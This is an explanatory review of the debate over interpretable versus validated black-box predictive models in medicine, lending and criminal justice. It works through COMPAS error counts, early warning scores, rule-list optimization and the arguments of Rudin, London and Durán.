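# Interpretable model, validated black box or no automation: how to choose in high-stakes decisions

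## The three options and the terms needed to compare them

Hospitals, lenders and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a bed in intensive care, who gets a loan and who is released before trial. A predictive model is a formula or program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as the chance that the person will die, default or commit a crime. Some of these models are simple enough for a nurse to work through on paper. Others are so large, or so closely guarded, that nobody who acts on the output can check how the model produced it. Researchers have argued since the mid-2010s over which kind should be used in decisions with grave consequences, and some think neither should.

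A hospital that wants early warning when ward patients are getting worse can use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for vital signs and was developed by Britain's Royal College of Physicians. It can also use eCART, a machine-learning model made of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. A third choice is the Epic Deterioration Index, from Epic, which supplies many hospitals with their records software. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic has not made the index's structure or parameters public.

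Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared these scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven campuses. They used AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. eCART reached 0.895, NEWS 0.829 and Epic's index 0.808. So one opaque model beat the points score and another lost to it. (The authors list a company, AgileMD, among their affiliations, which is a reason to want the comparison repeated by people with no commercial tie.)

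The hospital can also use none of these and leave the decision to its nurses and doctors. Its options are an interpretable model, a black box that has passed tests on outside data, or no automation. Each option has defenders. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants interpretable models to be the default. The philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy shown in careful tests matters more than an explanation of how a model works. Angelina Wang and co-authors object to predictive optimization, their term for decisions that rest on machine-learned predictions of a person's future.

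### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model has a form that lets a person follow how the inputs produce the output. Points scores like NEWS and short rule lists are examples. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a rule list for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data. An additive model is more flexible. It has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values read off the curves to make a prediction.

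Interpretability is a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models with one light constraint, such as a rule that the output must rise as a certain input rises. A model's length also matters, because a person can hold five conditions in mind but not 200.

Interpretability also depends on the domain and the reader. Using few variables makes a model of tabular data easier to understand, but using few pixels would not make a model of X-rays any clearer. For images, Rudin favours networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of known examples. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines interpretable AI as directly understandable to developers and domain experts, so a model could meet that definition even if the defendant or patient could not understand any of it.

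Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary and its owner keeps the workings secret. eCART is a black box in both senses. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model less complicated. Outsiders can at least see which variables a complicated public model uses and probe it, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that is secret.

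The recurring criminal justice example below is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of Northpointe, now Equivant. It turns answers to more than 130 questions into risk scores from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida has used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Experts designed it without a learning algorithm, and Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it.

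A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black box's output after the fact. One common method explains a single case, such as one loan applicant. The analyst runs slightly altered copies of the applicant's data through the black box and fits a simple model to the results, with a penalty for complexity. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) traces this local approach to work from 2016. It traces another approach, which fits one readable model to the entire black box, to 1996.

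Another method, SHAP, splits a single prediction into contributions from each input. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15%, where the average is 10%: age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four and current medication subtracts one. These contributions account exactly for the five-point difference, but they apply only to this patient and don't show what rule the model will use for the next one.

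Explanations of this kind can only approximate the black box. Rudin argues that if one matched it everywhere, nobody would need the black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes the same point in its definitions, where a model with a completely faithful stand-in is an interpretable model.

### Counting a model's errors

The counts below come from ProPublica's 2016 news investigation, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest, then searched the records of 7,214 Broward County defendants for a new arrest within two years.

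| | Score 1–4 (not flagged) | Score 5–10 (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 2,035 of 3,251, or 62.6%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 2,681 of 3,963, or 67.7%. A judge with a flagged defendant in court needs the positive predictive value instead, which is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 2,035 of 3,317, or 61%.

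*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a fault in the data behind the table. Among defendants screened too late for a full two-year follow-up, ProPublica kept those with a new arrest and dropped those without. Correcting this lowers the share with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. Specificity does not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and sensitivity barely changes. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the lower rate reduces the positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%. A flag from the same model is therefore less likely to be correct in a county where fewer people reoffend.

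The table counts arrests. Arrest is the target, meaning the recorded quantity that the model predicts. The construct, meaning what a court cares about, is crime. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police do not catch everyone who offends, and they arrest some people who have not.

A threshold turns a score into a decision, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Edelson and colleagues report how well NEWS predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours at two thresholds. With an alert at 5 points or more, sensitivity is 51.5%, specificity is 94.5%, and about nine alerts in ten are false. With the alert at 7, specificity rises to 98.5% and about eight alerts in ten are false, but sensitivity drops to 31.5%, so the hospital misses more of the patients it wanted to find. The data alone can't determine which threshold is better. *On the Uses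 and Abuses of Regression Models* stresses that this depends on how much harm each error does in the setting at hand.

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. It summarizes how well the model ranks people across all thresholds. The achievable AUC varies by field. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 where prediction is hard. ProPublica calculated 0.664 for the ten-point COMPAS score on a closely related measure. Northpointe reported 0.68 in its own study and cited a rule of thumb under which 0.70 is satisfactory.

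Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the event. AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted probability does not change the ranking. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and obtained an AUC of 0.81. The model was well calibrated for predicted risks up to 15%, but its predictions above 20% were too high. They do not think this makes the model unusable, because a doctor will probably treat a patient at high risk and one at very high risk the same way.

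Researchers often don't check calibration. The 2020 systematic review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that 82% of external validation articles reported how well a score separated patients who had the predicted outcome from those who did not, but only 18% reported calibration.

External validation means testing a finished model on data from people, places or periods not used to build it. The tester applies the model exactly as specified, without refitting it, and compares its predictions with outcomes. Testing on patients similar to the original ones shows whether the model's performance can be reproduced, while testing on patients from another country or another kind of clinic shows whether it also performs well in a different setting. The difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is now applied to is called distribution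 shift.

eCART's record gives an idea of how much the setting matters. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports AUCs of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS in its retrospective validation data, against 0.895 and 0.829 at Yale New Haven. Both figures differ by about 0.06 between the two studies, while the gap between the scores barely changes. A vendor's AUC without the population behind it is worth little; a comparison of two scores on the same patients is worth a good deal more.

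Interpretable models need this testing as much as black boxes do, because a clear rule can still be wrong. One successful test is also not enough. Riley and colleagues write that "a model is never completely validated", because populations differ and medical care changes.

### How far the model enters the decision

A model can advise, decide subject to human review, or decide alone. When it advises, a person makes the decision and may ignore the model's output, as when rapid response nurses at four of the Yale New Haven campuses received alerts on mobile devices. When it decides subject to review, its decision stands unless a person overturns it, as when software declines a loan and an officer can reverse the refusal. When it decides alone, nobody is in a position to intervene. Advice effectively becomes a decision when the person always follows it. The distinction also matters legally, because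 European data-protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing".

A system can combine these options through deferral, in which a model decides only the cases where it has sufficient evidence and passes on the rest. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests such a design on records of 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules decide the cases they can certify, and in one version of the test a black box decides the deferred cases.

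No automation means that no model output enters the decision. People decide by judgement, by rules they have agreed on after deliberation, such as first come, first served, or by lottery. Computers may still hold the records. A hospital where nurses add up NEWS points by hand is using a model, because the total serves as a prediction that prompts the response. This is true even though the current version, NEWS2, is based on expert opinion. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, all of which a doctor at the bedside can consider. Unaided doctors also have a sensitivity and a specificity, even if nobody has measured them.

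### What makes a decision high-stakes

Severity comes first. Jail, untreated illness and the loss of a home are far more serious than a poor film recommendation. Reversibility can matter as much. A lender can approve a loan next month that it refused today, but no court can give back weeks spent in a cell. Scale also matters, because a flaw in a shared score recurs wherever institutions use it. Broward County scored 18,610 people with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014, far more than any one careless judge would see.

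It also matters whether the people affected can refuse. A borrower can try another bank, unless every bank buys the same score, but a defendant cannot choose another court and an unconscious patient cannot object. Recourse is a closely related term that means a person's practical ability to change or overturn the decision. Someone who pays off a debt may reverse a credit refusal, but nobody can change their age, which is one of the conditions in Rudin's rule list.

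The two kinds of error in a single decision can do quite different amounts of harm. If a ward alarm fails to sound, a patient may die. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit from a nurse, and the next set of readings can correct the mistake. But Edelson and colleagues warn that if a tool raises too many false alarms, staff are likely to ignore it, or it will draw nurses and critical-care beds away from patients who need them more.

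### How the debate took shape

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical risk model that had learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the model did not account for the aggressive care that such patients usually receive. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that kept them safe.

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI. The announcement included a chart showing a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin later complained that the chart had no data behind it. The same year, a ProPublica investigation concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Northpointe defended the score on other measures,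 and positive predictive value was close for the two groups, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her co-authors submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Her paper against explaining black boxes dates from the same period, and London published his defence of well-tested black boxes in 2019. Researchers are still testing Rudin's claim. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes its results as leaning against her claim but not settling it.

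## The case for interpretable models by default

Rudin argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure or number of prior offences. The simple models include short rule lists and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability), and the complex ones include neural networks. She therefore calls it a myth, at least as a general rule, that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can read, though many who buy or build predictive models assume this. When she wrote, she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

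Part of Rudin's evidence comes from her own work on New York City's power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and preparing it again. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that logistic regression let the team discuss results with the power engineers, whose comments helped to correct the dataset. A benchmark that holds the data fixed doesn't measure these gains. Still, a team could use a simple model to find and correct faults in the data, then fit a black box to the corrected version, and this work doesn't show that the black box would do worse.

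Her next argument is that black-box scores are hard to combine with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to take into account separately. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already covers the charge, and even one who does has no good way to work out how far to adjust a score whose inputs are secret.

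Models with more inputs also leave more room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) would contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three inputs. Most errors probably won't move a score across a threshold, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. This argument counts against long questionnaires more than against opacity, though, because staff would still have to enter all the answers even if Northpointe published COMPAS.

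### How analysts build interpretable models

Older algorithms for making rules, such as the 1984 decision-tree method CART, add conditions one at a time and then prune some of them. They may use 200 conditions where five would predict as well. Rudin's alternative is to define what makes a model good and then search for the best one. The search minimizes this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

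For a rule list, the size is the number of rules. The analyst chooses λ, the amount of extra training error they will accept to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 34% of cases and a ten-rule list misclassifies 30%. The short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the short list has the lower score and is preferred. With λ at 0.001, the scores are 0.343 and 0.310, and the long list is preferred.

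An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) solves this problem for rule lists. From the Broward County data it produced the rearrest rules given earlier. The rules apply in order, and the first one that a person meets decides the prediction:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
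- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but meets both conditions of the second, so the list predicts arrest. On his 24th birthday, with no new offence, the prediction changes to no arrest. A defence lawyer can see and challenge that change. She can also see that the list flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and that it does not use the current charge. According to Rudin, the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

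Checking every possible rule list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them without checking them individually. It finished the Broward County problem in under a minute. Because it finds the true minimum, an analyst who gets a poor model knows the problem is the data, the type of model or the choice of λ, not a failed search. The guarantee covers only the training data and the stated objective, which treats a missed rearrest and a false flag as equally bad. A court may well weigh those errors differently.

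Points scores are much older than machine learning. A 1928 score for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could read the score, but that did not make it fair. RiskSLIM, a more recent algorithm, learns the points from data. It allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for each input with non-zero points. It measures error by logistic loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more heavily, so λ no longer translates directly into percentage points of error. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding the weights is simpler but tends to lose accuracy. An exact search is hard because ten inputs, each with 21 possible point values, already allow nearly 17 trillion scores. RiskSLIM can still solve problems with a moderate number of inputs within minutes. Rudin's example, which predicts arrest within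 three years of release, has five terms.

Rule lists and points scores usually cut a continuous input such as age into bands. An additive model's curves can follow it more closely. As a formula, the model is:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pair terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the baseline, and each f is the curve for one input. A pair term is a heat map for two inputs that act together, such as age and cancer. A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −1 to about 27% and −2 to about 12%.

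The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, is a widely used model of this kind. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, using one input at a time to fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors. The trees for each input, such as age, add up to that input's curve. The algorithm also looks for useful pairs of inputs, and it averages the curves from several subsamples of the data to make them more stable. In a benchmark from the software's own documentation, the model matched or beat a leading black-box method on three public datasets.

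### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation in 2001 after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose training error is within some margin θ of the best model's. If θ is 0.01, the set includes models up to one percentage point less accurate than the best. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

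Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this under the assumption that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and all its near neighbours, one of those neighbours is a simple model that is also nearly as accurate as the best model. As an easy check, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If all of them perform about equally well on new cases, the set may be large, and the harder search for a readable model is probably worth the effort.

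In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise would make the set large in medicine or criminal justice. Noise is the part of an outcome that the recorded inputs do not determine. For example, two defendants with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them finds a job.

Semenova and colleagues start their argument with how noise affects a model's errors. If a model is wrong about 10% of people and chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the model becomes wrong about 26%, and the variance of its error, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance makes the error on a sample a poorer guide to the error on new people. A competent analyst notices the gap when testing on held-out data and moves to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one, and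 an even simpler model may do so too. Semenova and colleagues show this last effect on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under stated assumptions. They aimed to show that each step is plausible in a natural setting, not to prove it for every case.

By 2025 Rudin had turned this into a direct answer to Breiman, who thought that accuracy generally required complexity. She argues that when the Rashomon set is large, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Her argument requires that the outcomes be noisy enough and that simple models be able to approximate the complex ones. She accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where labels have little noise, as with a picture of a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example where the argument does not apply, because a complicated function determines the labels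 without noise.

Some of the disagreement with Breiman is about the word "simple". Rudin calls any model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimized trees, and she thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees. One of his critics at the time, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, reported that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

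Rudin adds that neural networks have made no real progress on noisy problems "because they can't". The theory doesn't support so strong a claim. Noise depends on what the institution records. An outcome that looks random given ten columns of a table may be much more predictable given scans and doctors' notes. The argument compares models that use the same inputs, so it cannot show that a simple model of the table will match a complex model that also uses the scans.

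A large Rashomon set also lets experts choose among equally accurate models by other standards, which Rudin welcomes. Liyanage and Thayasivam, for example, retuned an income model with a penalty for giving men and women different rates of positive predictions. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. But equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. If one model would release a defendant and another would not, the choice between them decides the case, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

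### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project chose logistic regression for use with patients, after a separate rule-learning program found the asthma pattern described earlier. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

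The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it. It was less accurate than the network, by a large margin on the first dataset.

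Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 curves and 10 pair terms to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for a model built from boosted decision trees. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the additive model came close to it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the original project had not noticed and that may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The heart-rate curve also showed that the dataset contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded all normal rates as zero.

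London argues that the network was right about asthma patients' risk of dying under standard care, but the project wanted to know who would be in danger without hospital treatment. Its data could not show this for anyone, because every outcome reflected the care the patient had received. With detailed treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London therefore wants institutions to match the data to the decision and to use a model only for tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy. He also warns that people may mistake the associations in readable models for causes.

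He is right about where the error came from, but editing the model does not supply the missing data. Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthma patients no extra risk, although without treatment they are in much more danger than others. Any value above zero would be a guess. Related inputs such as wheezing may also carry some of the effect. People caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors knew, but the same model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues cannot say whether these come from retirement, changes in treatment or chance.

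But London's remedy requires somebody to notice that the data don't fit the task, and ordinary testing would not have helped. Held-out patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so learning the pattern would have improved the network's AUC. A trial that sent low-risk patients home could have exposed the error, but it would have endangered the patients with asthma. Reading one rule exposed the error before any such trial and took almost no effort.

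The rule came from a model the researchers fitted alongside the network. The case is therefore strong evidence for fitting and reading an interpretable model before deploying anything, and weaker evidence that the deployed model must be interpretable. The researchers' original worry supports the stricter conclusion, because even after someone had fixed the asthma problem, nobody could have listed the network's other mistakes.

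### How far simplicity can go

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) thinks that simplicity appeals to people for reasons that may have little to do with patients. He points out that scientists and philosophers usually prefer the simpler theory, other things being equal, and asks for better grounds for this preference once the discussion moves beyond toy examples. He distinguishes a strong programme, which uses only simple models, from a moderate one, which builds interpretable parts into deep networks. He says the strong programme may not be feasible in clinical medicine.

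He also argues that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients. Developers could instead train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading cues from the images. He doubts that either would be enough alone, since privacy rules restrict medical data and there are too many possible cues to remove. Some networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays had relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. In the end Grote favours the moderate programme, giving as an example a mammography network that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

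This is close to what Rudin recommends for images, so the objection narrows her position more than it refutes it. But calling such a network "interpretable" stretches the word, because a person can see which parts of two images it compares but not how its deeper layers measure their similarity. Additive models can also become too large for a person to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict hospital readmissions. Rather than try to examine every term, they showed the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients.

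In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) agree with Rudin that high-stakes medicine should prefer inherently interpretable models to explanations of black boxes. They want developers to treat interpretability as a design requirement from the start, but concede that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex data such as genomes and scans. One of their alternatives groups genes by biological pathway and learns how much weight to give each group. A version of this method predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as competing methods, using far fewer features. A doctor can see which pathways the model relies on and check them against biology, but this reveals much less than following the calculation for one patient would.

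### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin offers two possible mandates. The first would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The second, weaker mandate would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable modelling methods.

Both proposals still allow black boxes. The first favours a readable model when it is as accurate as the black box, and the second would show buyers how much accuracy they gain by accepting an opaque model. Under the first, a company that sold a black box despite an equally accurate readable alternative could face something like a charge of false advertising. Rudin thinks this could remove proprietary rearrest scores from the market, and possibly some credit scores.

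Companies have reason to resist interpretable models, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Some defenders of secrecy say that it stops people from gaming a score. She replies that people should be able to raise a well-designed credit score only by becoming more creditworthy. Interpretable models also take more expert time and computation to build, but she considers this cheaper than using a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. She admits that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help.

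Both of Rudin's proposals depend on details she leaves open. The first mandate must specify a measure, a population and a margin for "the same level of performance", or a vendor could escape it with a trivial advantage in AUC. A vendor could satisfy the second by tuning the interpretable model badly. She describes researchers doing this because they gain from making rival methods look weak, and she relies on the threat of public criticism to keep companies careful. A regulator would do better to have an independent team fit the interpretable model to the vendor's data.

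## The case for accurate models that have been well tested

Rudin's first mandate would still allow a black box that predicts better than any readable model, and London addresses that case. He starts with why people want explanations from experts. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a thicker beam, because engineers know how loads, materials and designs interact. The explanation lets others judge the decision and hold the engineer responsible for avoidable mistakes. Critics of black boxes expect the same kind of explanation from a doctor who relies on a model.

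London replies that medicine rarely has knowledge of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Much everyday clinical judgement is also hard to explain. A doctor who decides that a trial's result does not apply to an older patient with several illnesses is relying on associations learned from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might decide otherwise.

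Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

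London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of whether something works are a better ground for trust than an account of why it should work. Choosing a less accurate model can then harm patients, and London writes that without concrete assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that 500 of them have. A model with a sensitivity of 90% finds 450 of them, and one with a sensitivity of 86% finds 430. On London's view, the hospital should not use the second model unless it brings some other benefit that makes up for the 20 extra missed cases.

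He also doubts that doctors can learn what they want to know by reading a model. One model of hospital readmission associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk. A doctor who sees this association still doesn't know what causes readmissions or how to prevent them.

This is a strong argument against banning black boxes from medicine, but it does not apply where a readable model is equally accurate. The history of mastectomy shows that a good explanation cannot replace a test. However, the asthma case suggests that a tested model may be safer if people can read it.

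### What London asks of a black box

London attaches conditions that resemble the rules for drugs:

- Hospitals use the model only for the specific task on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, as a drug's label names the conditions it treats.
- Developers test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for the limits beyond which its accuracy breaks down.
- Before clinical use, researchers compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and they measure outcomes that matter clinically. Where people do the same task, researchers compare their accuracy with the model's.
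- After deployment, the hospital keeps auditing the model and reassesses its accuracy as medical care changes.

A high AUC falls far short of these conditions. The AUCs from Yale New Haven measure how well each score ranked patients, not whether fewer patients died when nurses received its alerts. By London's own analogy, a black box that has only done well on stored records is like a compound entering development, and most of those fail. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle here than complexity, because a hospital can hardly audit a model if the vendor won't let outsiders run test cases or changes the model without notice.

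### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

London relies on a comparison with drugs. The philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors reach a similar position from reliabilism, a general theory of justified belief. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot follow the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

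Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person could check. Goldman's version doesn't require people to have grounds for thinking that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have them, because one bad component can spoil a result. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of segregated neighbourhoods if the program meant to place residents at random fails to do so. Each check on a simulation must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

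They name four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that they share.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked in earlier programs earn some trust, and methods that have failed lose it.
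- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because an expert's view can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the account to medicine. If a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses has this kind of support, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even if none of them can trace the calculation. They argue that a post hoc explanation would not provide the same justification, because the program that produces it, such as one that draws a heat map over a scan, is also opaque and would need its own explanation. Rudin also rejects post hoc explanations, and this argument does not apply to a three-rule list that a doctor can read directly. At one point Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with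 their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which Durán misreads as meaning that it classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that the output still cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not represent.

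He therefore looks for three kinds of support: technical performance, a sound connection to what the field already knows, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. He adds that a model may be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

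This rules out the face classifier, but it makes the theory harder to apply. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model is reliable. An opaque model's connection to existing knowledge is also hard to check. The face classifier is easy to reject because its only input is a photograph. But if a model draws on thousands of entries in a medical record, finding out whether it relies on sensible ones requires some of the insight into its workings that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

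### The accuracy of the doctor who uses the model

A diagnostic model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* that London overlooks this. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and the paper cites research that links this reluctance to opacity. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate model which doctors understand may do patients more good, and that always putting accuracy first could itself be a lethal prejudice.

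An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 92% and a readable model in 89%. The doctors adopt the black box's answer in 30% of cases and the readable model's answer in 80%, but they can't tell which of a model's answers are right. They will then be right in 83.6% of cases with the black box and in 87.2% with the readable model. Experiments would have to test whether doctors really adopt a readable model's answers so much more often.

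London's third condition deals with much of this objection. A trial against standard care measures what happens to patients when doctors have the model, so any advice they ignore will weaken the model's results. The objection applies more strongly to people who infer a benefit to patients from an AUC. Hatherley and colleagues also say that designers have reason to cater to doctors' preference for readable models, even if it is a prejudice, because a model can't help patients if doctors don't use it. That is sensible for a product about to go on sale, but it is a poor basis for a lasting rule because good trial results might change the preference.

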